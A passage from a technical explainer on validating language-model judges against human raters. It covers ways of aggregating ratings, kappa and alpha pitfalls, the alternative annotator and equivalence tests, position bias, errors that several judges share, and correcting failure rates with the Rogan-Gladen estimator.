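Some of those 14 errors may be the majority's mistakes, and some of the responses may have no clear right answer. No human rater would match the majority every time either. A fairer standard may be whether the judge does as well as another human rater.

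### From several ratings to one label

Evaluators usually combine ratings by majority vote, by taking the mean, or by adjudication, in which the raters discuss the item or an expert decides. Each method discards some of the information in the individual ratings. Suppose three people rate the helpfulness of three responses from 1 to 5.

| Ratings | Mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| **3, 3, 3** | 3 | 3 |
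| **1, 3, 5** | 3 | None |
| **1, 4, 4** | 3 | 4 |

The mean can be the same for a response that every rater finds mediocre and one that raters disagree about. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as being as large as the step from 4 to 5. The majority vote discards the 1 in the last row, which might come from the only rater who noticed a serious factual error.

Adjudication gives a rater who noticed an error a chance to point it out. But the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed, and it may reflect the view of the most senior or persuasive person in the discussion. Evaluators should therefore keep the original ratings, whichever method they use to choose the final label.

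The best way to combine people's ratings depends on why they disagree. If each of three raters mislabels 10% of responses by accident, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong on 2.8% of responses. Voting works well here because the raters are trying to find the same answer.

Majority voting works less well when people hold different views. Suppose a third of the public would find a certain joke offensive. A panel of three people drawn at random would label it offensive about 26% of the time, so the label depends on who happens to be on the panel. A panel of 300 would almost always label it acceptable, but that label still leaves out the third who object. Evaluators can avoid this by recording the share of raters who chose each label and comparing it with how often the judge gives that label when it rates the same item repeatedly.

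### Agreement with an average

A judge often agrees with the combined human rating more closely than people agree with one another. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) found this in *BEYOND THIRD-PERSON AUDITS*, an audit of whether chatbots give different advice to users with different Chilean names. One language-model judge scored how technical each answer was and another how helpful it was, both from 1 to 5. Five people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 198 answers. Each answer received three human ratings, which the researchers averaged.

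The judges' scores had Spearman correlations of 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness with the average human rating. Both were higher than the agreement between individual raters. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest this is because averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that any two people's scores have a correlation of *r*, that the judge's correlation with a single person is *q*, and that everyone's scores are equally spread out. The judge's correlation with the average of *k* people is then

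*q* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

Averaging the raters' scores cancels part of the variation peculiar to each rater without changing how strongly the human score varies with the judge's score. The correlation between the human and judge scores therefore rises, even though the judge is no better.

| Correlation between two people | One more person against the average of three | A judge that knows exactly what the raters have in common |
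|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| **0.40** | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The middle column shows that a fourth person would also appear to agree better with the three raters than they agree with one another. For technicality, a fourth person would match the judge's 0.557 if the correlation between two people were about 0.44. For helpfulness, the equivalent figure is 0.31. The judge did better than a typical extra rater only if people's correlation with one another was below those values. (The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's.)

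The last column shows the highest correlation any judge could achieve if the raters' remaining differences were random. When two raters' scores correlate at 0.20, even an ideal judge's scores would correlate at only 0.65 with the average of three raters.

Comparing judge-human agreement with human-human agreement can also mislead when the two are measured on different items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon their positions when users challenge them with philosophical arguments. The judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.514 with human labels on 152 items, while two people had a kappa of 0.395 with each other on the 30 items they had both labelled. On those 30 items, the judge's kappa with people was between 0.405 and 0.469, so much of its apparent advantage disappeared. With so few items, the human kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about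 0.1 to 0.7. Au and Noronha sensibly conclude only that the two kinds of agreement are similar.

### A kappa that rests on nine cases

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, shows that the human ratings used to validate a judge can be unreliable. The study measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy, in 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini. The judge, also a Gemini model, had a kappa of 0.78 with the consensus of human raters, but the raters agreed with one another much less.

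The five raters were Keough and four people from his immediate circle, and three of the five were members of his family. They were not properly blind to the study's hypotheses. Each of the 73 responses they checked received about three ratings.

Only 9 of the 73 responses were positive cases, so the confidence interval for kappa is wide, from 0.42 to 1.00. If a judge found six of the nine positive cases and raised no false alarms on the other 64 responses, its kappa would be 0.78. Finding one more would raise kappa to 0.86, and finding one fewer would lower it to 0.69.

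The sample also over-represented responses on which the judge's three votes differed widely, so the kappa doesn't apply to the full set of 8,830 responses.

Keough mainly argues that a verdict of "refused" or "complied" misses differences that a score from 1 to 5 can capture. The evidence for the judge's graded ratings is weaker than the kappa suggests, since the rank correlation between the judge and people ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 across the three generations of Gemini.

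Keough discloses the raters' identities, has withdrawn an agreement figure from an earlier version, and describes the human ratings as a consistency check rather than independent ground truth. That description is fair, because either a good judge or a mediocre one could have produced the 0.78.

### Items with more than one reasonable answer

Raters may also disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. A long reply may be helpful to one reader and tedious to another, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on its cultural context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that the usual way of collecting labels hides it and can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

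Most validations use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one answer. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which is every answer the rater considers reasonable. On a pass/fail question, a rater has two options but three possible response sets: pass, fail, or both. Forced choice can't distinguish a rater who is sure that an output passes from one who considers either verdict reasonable but picks "pass".

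An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three causes of variation in human ratings with the formula

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

Here *θ* is the share of raters who would choose each response set if they thought carefully. The matrix *E* describes how often carelessness leads them to report a different set. The matrix *F* describes how they pick one answer when they have to, and *O* is the share who pick each answer.

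Evaluators who use forced choice see only *O*, and many different values of *θ* can produce it. For example, suppose half of the raters fail a response. They might disagree, with half considering it a clear failure and half a clear pass, or they might all agree that both verdicts are reasonable and choose at random.

This can make the better judge look worse. Suppose people find both verdicts reasonable for a response, but nearly all choose "pass" when they must pick one.

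| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable verdicts** | Pass or failure | Pass or failure | Pass only |
| **Forced choice** | Pass | Failure | Pass |
| **Matches people's forced choice** | | No | Yes |
| **Matches people's response set** | | Yes | No |

Judge A's assessment of the response exactly matches that of the human raters, but it breaks the tie differently. If many responses are like this, Judge B will score higher on forced-choice agreement.

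The difference matters when evaluators use the labels to make decisions. Guerdan and colleagues use a number called β to describe how raters resolve doubtful cases. It is the probability that a rater who picked the negative answer also considers the positive one reasonable. In the worked example, the positive answer is "failure". Suppose β is 0.3, and a team wants to block any response that at least half of raters could reasonably call a failure.

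For each of 24 responses, one rater in three chose "failure", so the majority vote passed them. But about 30% of the raters who chose "pass" would also accept "failure", which brings the expected share who would accept it to 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 53%. Counting those raters makes all 24 responses failures and raises the prevalence of failures from 20% to 32%. If 8 of the judge's 16 false alarms were on those 24 responses, its FNR rises from 25% to 41% and its FPR falls from 10% to 6%, even though its verdicts are the same.

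To see how this affects the choice of judge, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each language model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For each of several agreement measures, they chose the judge that scored best and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs have some property.

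The models differed greatly in how they resolved doubtful cases, with estimates of β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of how closely a judge's answers follow the distribution of people's answers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error.

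In the final version of their paper, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The loss was typically smaller, and on some tasks both approaches selected the same judge.

Their preferred measure compares the share of raters who included each answer in their response sets with the share of the judge's runs that did. It squares the difference for each answer and adds up the results. For example, if 53% of raters and 60% of the judge's runs include "failure", that answer contributes 0.07², or about 0.005. A lower average over the items means closer agreement.

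An important weakness of the experiment is that the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They tried a range of values for β but used the same value for every item in a task. The results therefore show how much the ranking of judges could change, but not how much it would change if real people gave response sets. People might also tick several answers to avoid a difficult decision, which would make clear cases look doubtful.

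The practical advice is still useful, and some of it is easy to follow. Evaluators can add an option such as "either verdict is reasonable" and tell raters when to use it. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset to estimate how people resolve doubtful cases. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

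### The alternative annotator test

Neither a correlation nor a kappa tells evaluators whether a judge is good enough to take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes/no answer. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items, and it compares the judge with each rater in turn:

1. **Leave one person out.** For each response, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded person.
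2. **Compare the two shares.** The judge scores a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person scores a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. A tie gives both a point. Dividing by the number of responses gives each side's advantage probability, ρ.
3. **Allow for cost.** People cost more than a language model, so subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's ρ. The judge wins if a one-sided *t*-test shows that its ρ is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
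4. **Count the wins.** Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical scores, the test measures how far the judge and the left-out rater each are from the remaining raters' scores, instead of counting matches. With fewer than 30 items, Calderon and colleagues recommend replacing the *t*-test with a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

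In the worked example, most comparisons between the judge and the excluded person are ties. One does better than the other only when they disagree and the other two people agree with each other. The excluded person does better on the 12 responses where the judge contradicted all three people, and the judge does better where it sided with the other two against the excluded person. The judge sided with two people against the third on 22 responses, and the table assumes that the third person was A on 8 of them, B on 7 and C on 7.

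| Person left out | Person does better | Judge does better | Tie | Person's ρ minus judge's ρ | *p* if ε = 0.05 | *p* if ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | 8 | 180 | 0.020 | 0.09 | Below 0.001 |
| **B** | 12 | 7 | 181 | 0.025 | 0.13 | Below 0.001 |
| **C** | 12 | 7 | 181 | 0.025 | 0.13 | Below 0.001 |

The judge beats all three people if ε is 0.10 and none of them if ε is 0.05, so evaluators need to choose ε before they see the results and be able to defend their choice. An ε of 0.10 means accepting a judge even if, out of every 100 responses, a person does better on up to 10 more than the judge does. The judge did slightly worse than every person it beat, so "wins" is a generous word.

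The many ties cause a more serious problem when failures are uncommon. Each person does better than the judge that passes everything on the 28 responses that all three people called failures. If the three people dissented equally often, the judge does better than each of them on the eight responses that only that person called a failure. The difference in ρ is 0.10, so this judge fails the test if ε is 0.10 but beats all three people if ε is 0.20. At a prevalence of 2%, it would pass even with an ε of 0.10, because people could do better on at most four of the 200 responses. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a judge of rare failures should use it.

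To compare several judges, they recommend averaging each judge's ρ over the people it is compared with. The share of wins doesn't show how large the wins were, and with only three people it can take just four values. But ties raise the average ρ too. It is 0.94 for the judge in the worked example and 0.86 for the one that passes everything. The 0.86 is the probability that this judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person on a response, even though it never finds a failure.

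Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both long superseded, passed the test on eight. Giving the models worked examples usually helped, but asking them to reason step by step or combining several verdicts did not bring similar gains.

### Raters who label different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every item. On crowdsourcing sites, workers often label a few items and leave, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three creators of the earlier test, presents a version that works without that record. Each item must still have at least three human labels, but different people can label different items.

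The test draws a bootstrap sample of items and takes a fixed number of human labels for each, such as three. It then replaces one of each item's labels, chosen at random, with the judge's and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. Repeating this many times shows whether the judge preserves the agreement among people.

A small fall in alpha is acceptable. At the panel size used to set the allowance, the permitted fall is

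0.1 × (1 − human alpha),

so that disagreement can rise by up to a tenth. For other panel sizes, the test adjusts the allowance, because replacing one label in ten affects alpha less than replacing one in three. The judge passes if the fall stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In the worked example, human alpha is 0.651, so the basic allowance lets it fall to 0.616. Replacing one person's label with the judge's lowers it to 0.610 on average, so the judge narrowly fails. The judge that passes everything would lower alpha to 0.26. Because alpha corrects for chance, this test fails such a judge, whereas the unmodified earlier test can pass it.

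Omar and colleagues also compared the tests in simulations where they knew whether the judge was more accurate than the raters. At any given rate of wrongly accepting worse judges, the new test accepted more of the better judges than either the alternative annotator test or the equivalence test described below. About 100 items were often enough. But the simulations assume that every item has a correct label, which raters see with some noise, so the results may not carry over to items with several reasonable answers.

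Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, including 11 that the older tests couldn't handle. The judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each judge. Some of that increase may be luck, because five attempts give a judge more chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is little reason to skip the test on another.

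### Testing for equivalence

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ask whether anyone could tell from the pattern of agreement that a language model had joined the raters. They replace each person in turn with the model and recalculate alpha, using the same bootstrap samples for the original and altered groups. The model passes only if two one-sided tests both succeed, one showing that alpha hasn't fallen by more than a set margin and the other that it hasn't risen by more than that margin.

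It passed on MovieLens, a collection of people's film ratings (*p* = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a set of political claims for fact-checking (*p* = 0.155). A high *p*-value here means that researchers haven't shown equivalence, whereas in an ordinary test it means that they haven't shown a difference. The model may rate PolitiFact claims differently from people, or there may have been too little data to tell.

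Equivalence is a reasonable goal for someone who wants to simulate human raters, including their inconsistencies. It suits a judge less well, because a judge can fail an equivalence test by agreeing with people more than they agree with one another. In the worked example, replacing one person with a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would raise alpha from 0.65 to 0.76. This judge would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, but it would pass both AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test, because neither penalises a judge for the higher agreement.

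### Passing against poor raters

All three tests compare the judge with the people who supplied the human labels, so a judge can pass easily if those people labeled poorly. Suppose three people label 200 responses by tossing coins. A judge that also tosses a coin agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, and with an ε of 0.10 it will usually pass the alternative annotator test.

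AltRA-Test has the same weakness when human agreement is very low. Replacing one of three labels with a guess removes two-thirds of the panel's alpha. If human alpha is 0.65, it falls by 0.43, far more than the allowance. If human alpha is 0.10, it falls by only 0.07, which is within the allowance of 0.09. With enough items, a judge that guesses would therefore pass whenever human alpha is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. This threshold excludes such cases, but not by much, and it is far below the minimum that Krippendorff recommends for relying on the labels themselves.

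If an expert works with two careless raters, a mediocre judge can still pass the alternative annotator test by outscoring the careless two while losing to the expert. It might even outscore the expert, because the test scores each person by their agreement with the others, and careless raters may agree with an expert no more often than with a mediocre judge.

High agreement among human raters helps only if they agree for good reasons. If all three raters overlook invented citations, a judge that also overlooks them will tie with every rater, while one that spots them will lose on every response that contains them.

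A judge can also match the panel as a whole while disagreeing with some of the people in it. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately within each group of raters, such as an age group, when evaluators want it to reflect each group's views. This requires at least three ratings per item from every group.

Passing therefore supports using the judge in place of one rater of the kind tested, and only on this task. Doing as well as crowd workers doesn't show that a judge can replace doctors or lawyers, or a whole panel of raters. A judge that mislabels 10% of responses is a fair substitute for one rater with the same error rate, but it would make more than three times as many errors as the majority vote of three such raters if the raters' mistakes are independent.

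## Judges that are consistent but wrong

Researchers can measure how well a judge agrees with people, with other judges, or with itself when it rates the same items again (test-retest reliability). The last two are easy to measure because they need no human labels, but they don't show whether the judge is valid.

Suppose the judge in the worked example grades the same 200 responses again and changes four verdicts, two in each direction. Its test-retest alpha is 0.94, but it must have repeated at least 22 of its 26 original errors. When a judge has high test-retest reliability, most of its errors are systematic, so taking a vote over several runs won't remove them.

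Low test-retest reliability is still a problem, because a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong some of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three language models three times each on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people chose the better of two chatbots' answers. Krippendorff's alpha between each model's own runs was only 0.27 to 0.56, and the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on just 61% of items.

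One remedy is to turn off sampling, the random element in how a language model chooses its words. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC, a benchmark for checking whether summaries are faithful to their sources. The table shows balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | Average single run | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
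| **DeepSeek-R1 (distilled)** | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| **Qwen 3 32B** | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Turning off sampling made the judges repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier report a drop in performance, but it is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Majority voting helped a little because it cancels some random errors.

### Position bias and the swap test

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 items labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They collected about 541,000 judgments, running every judge at the setting that minimises random variation.

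On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but also the largest position bias. Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order can't reveal this bias, because it pushes the verdict the same way each time. PARIKSHA swapped the answers, which can reveal it.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and never calls a tie. On 80 pairs it chooses the same answer both times, and on the other 20 it chooses whichever answer is shown first. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes its choice, is 20%. The answer shown first wins 80 of the 160 verdicts on the stable pairs and all 40 on the others, or 60% overall. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first answer's overall share of wins and one half, which is 0.10 here.

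Their published results for MT-Bench include these five judges:

| Judge | Test-retest alpha | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 8B** | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| **Minimax M2.7** | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Minimax M2.7 changed its choice almost as often as Qwen did, but about equally in both directions, so its position bias was small. It was also the least repeatable judge tested, and many of its changes may have been random.

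The position biases in the table look too high for their definition. Without ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, because each position gets one win when the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Qwen's bias should therefore be at most about 0.095, but the published figure is roughly equal to its flip rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure has the same problem. The published figures may be the first position's share of wins minus the second's, which would be double the bias as defined. Frequent ties could also explain the high figures, but these judges seem to have declared few.

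The flip rates still support the main conclusion. Qwen hardly ever changed its verdict when it was given the same comparison again, but it changed its choice on nearly one pair in five when the order of the answers was reversed.

On JudgeBench, Qwen's test-retest reliability was still 0.979, but its flip rate rose to 37% and its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.29. The median flip rate across judges rose from 9% to 17%, perhaps because position matters more when a judge can't tell which answer is right. However, the flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%.

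A common remedy, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), is to show the judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Evaluators can instead randomise the order, as they do for human raters.

Neither remedy makes the judge better at recognising a good answer. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, how often it gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warned that this might not mean higher accuracy. The swap test also detects only position effects, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would show no position bias and have perfect test-retest reliability. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. Two of the three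 judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91% of the time.

### Raw agreement and kappa on different items

Norman and colleagues' headline result is that, for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They present this gap as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Raw agreement does overstate it, but correcting for chance can't produce a gap that large here.

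Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. With this raw agreement, kappa would be 0.77 if chance agreement were one-third and 0.70 if it were one-half. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, which would mean that one verdict made up about four-fifths of the judge's verdicts and about four-fifths of the people's.

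Balanced labels lower chance agreement. For the judge in the worked example, chance agreement was 50% when half of the responses were failures and 87% when only 2% were. Norman and colleagues mistakenly say that MT-Bench's balanced labels raise chance agreement, and they attribute the large gap to this.

Ties appear to explain the rest of the gap. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement to exclude comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa uses all the human labels. A judge that never calls a tie gets all of those comparisons wrong, which lowers its kappa but not its raw agreement.

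The agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues published for MT-Bench, with and without ties, imply that about 22% of the human votes were ties. Language models tend to call far fewer ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn questions, far less often than people did.

The table shows how much difference this makes for Claude Sonnet 4, which has a published raw agreement of 0.843 and a kappa of 0.440. It assumes that the model never called a tie, that people called a tie in 22% of the comparisons, and that the model and the people chose each side equally often when they didn't call a tie.

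| Comparisons included | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without human ties** | 84.3% | 50% | 0.69 |
| **All** | 65.8% | 39% | 0.44 |

The second kappa matches the published one. The same assumptions give an alpha of 0.42, which also matches. About 18 points of the 40-point gap therefore come from leaving human ties out of only one of the figures, and about 22 from correcting for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa is 0.51, somewhat higher than the 0.45 these assumptions predict, probably because it identified some of the ties.

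The original MT-Bench results show the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. If chance agreement is one-third with ties and one-half without, the kappas are about 0.49 and 0.70. Raw agreement is then 17 points higher than kappa with ties and 15 points higher without, but comparing the 85% without ties to the 0.49 with ties would give a gap of 36. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Norman and colleagues' average gap was about 10 points, close to the 9 that chance agreement of one-half would produce.

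The low kappas on MT-Bench still show that the judges are poor at recognising ties. This matters more to someone who wants to know whether two answers are equally good than to someone who only wants to know which chatbot wins more often. In both cases, evaluators should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same comparisons.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where small differences could therefore move a judge several places. The benchmarks also measure different things, since a judge can share people's preferences between chatbot answers but be unable to tell which answer to a maths problem is correct.

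### Judges that agree with one another

Two judges can make the same mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a criterion for medical chatbots that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, they gave their judges a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then recorded that it had met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna, which gave only a score, also passed it.

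Judges can also share errors that are less obvious. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, using human ratings from PARIKSHA. The table gives the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of human raters, and pairs of one judge and one human rater.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
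|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic acceptability** | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| **Task quality** | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that the judges were as good as human raters. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check.

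Mukherjee and colleagues infer that the judges share a view of quality that differs from people's. If so, adding more judges of the same kind won't remove the difference. Based on the formula for averaged ratings, the mean score of a very large panel of such judges would correlate with one person's scores for linguistic acceptability at only about 0.35, compared with about 0.60 for a very large panel of people.

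All seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* were also better at noticing edits that broadened a scientific claim, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", than edits that made it sound more certain, such as removing "may". A panel of these judges would tend to miss the second kind of exaggeration, and the agreement among its members would not reveal the problem.

### Models as raters of hate speech

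Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates a rater's strictness from the properties of the item and the question. Their version is

log(*p*ₖ/*p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer *k*, and higher answers mean more hateful. The comment's hatefulness is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *δ*, and the extra hurdle for reaching answer *k* from the one below is *τ*ₖ. The rater's severity is *α*, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's coefficient. A rater with high severity needs stronger evidence before calling something hateful.

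Nine language models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments that more than 200 people had already rated. The table shows four of the questions. The last column gives the average of the weighted kappas that Sachdeva and Boudol calculated between each model's answers and the median human answer.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha among people | Krippendorff's alpha among models | Kappa, models and median person |
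|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it respectful?** | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.920 |
| **Does it call for violence?** | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.872 |
| **Does it call for mass killing?** | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.791 |
| **Is it hate speech?** | 0.662 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on every one of the ten questions except the one about mass killing. When asked whether a comment was hate speech, the models had their second-highest agreement with one another but their lowest agreement with people. From reading examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models tended to label a comment hate speech whenever it had negative language near a mention of a targeted group. Overall, all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.

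The models could also agree on their answers without using the five options as a graded scale. On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take stronger evidence than moving from "neither" to "agree". For the models, these thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and mass killing, even though agreement on violence was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758).

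Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about mass killing came first and the one about the comment's general sentiment came last. Most of the nine models then rated comments as less hateful. The change was statistically significant for four of them, whose odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Rerunning the models in the original order would not have revealed this effect, and comparing them with one another might not have either, because most of them shifted in the same direction.

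### Clearer instructions without better agreement with people

When several judges disagree, the instructions may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting the parts that cause the disagreement also brings the judges' ratings closer to people's. They recorded their hypotheses and tests in a version-control system before collecting the results, though not in an external registry.

The researchers tested five judges from three providers on three benchmarks: SummEval, the medical benchmark HealthBench, and USR, a set of chatbot conversations. A language model split each set of instructions into clauses. Using a fifth of the data, they found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and the model rewrote them without seeing any human labels. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The table shows how results on the remaining data changed from those with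 the original instructions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people | Measure of agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SummEval** | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | Kendall's tau |
| **HealthBench** | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | F1, averaged over both verdicts |
| **USR** | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | Spearman's correlation |

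On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with experts hardly changed. Rewriting the other clauses left alpha almost unchanged, so the choice of clauses mattered. The changes on HealthBench and USR did not meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. Agreement with people appeared to fall on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests.

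Han and Kim point out that they didn't run an equivalence test, so the SummEval result doesn't prove that agreement with people stayed the same. But its confidence interval makes a rise in tau of much more than 0.02 unlikely, so any benefit was small.

They suggest that rewriting an instruction can resolve an ambiguity the wrong way. For example, an instruction to check that a summary is relevant might mean that it should cover all the main points or that it should leave out minor ones. If the rewritten instruction specifies one meaning, all five judges may adopt it, even if the experts meant the other. A language model that never sees the experts' labels can't determine which meaning they used.

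The judges may have reached consensus more easily because three of the five were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the instructions. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find the unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

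## Correcting an evaluation's result for the judge's errors

The judge in the worked example fails 23% of the chatbot's responses, but people would fail only 20%. Evaluators who know the judge's false-negative and false-positive rates can calculate the human figure from the judge's. They can do the same for another chatbot whose responses nobody has labelled, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on those responses.

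### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flagged rate *y* is on average FPR + J*x*, where *x* is the true failure rate and J is Youden's J, or 1 − FNR − FPR. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The table applies it to three chatbots, using the 25% FNR and 10% FPR measured on chatbot A, the one in the worked example.

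| Chatbot | Flagged rate | Calculation | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 23% | (0.23 − 0.10)/0.65 | 20% |
| **B** | 14% | (0.14 − 0.10)/0.65 | 6.2% |
| **C** | 8% | (0.08 − 0.10)/0.65 | −3.1% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. They count a correct answer as the positive. If a failure is the positive instead, the flagged rate is too high when false alarms outnumber misses, which happens when the true failure rate is below FPR/(FPR + FNR). That threshold is 28.6% for this judge, so uncorrected rates make systems that fail less often than this look worse than they are, and systems that fail more often look better.

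Chatbot C's corrected rate is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses and catches 75% of failures should flag at least 10% of any chatbot's responses. If the judge assessed 10,000 of chatbot C's responses, chance variation is far too small to explain its flagged rate of 8%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, say such a result can mean that the error rates are wrong or that they don't carry over to the new population.

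Either could be true here. The interval for the judge's FPR starts at 6%, so the true rate could easily be 7%, which would put chatbot C's failure rate at about 1.5%. Or the judge could raise fewer false alarms on chatbot C than on chatbot A. Replacing the negative number with zero would hide the problem and wrongly suggest that chatbot C never fails.

### Three sources of uncertainty

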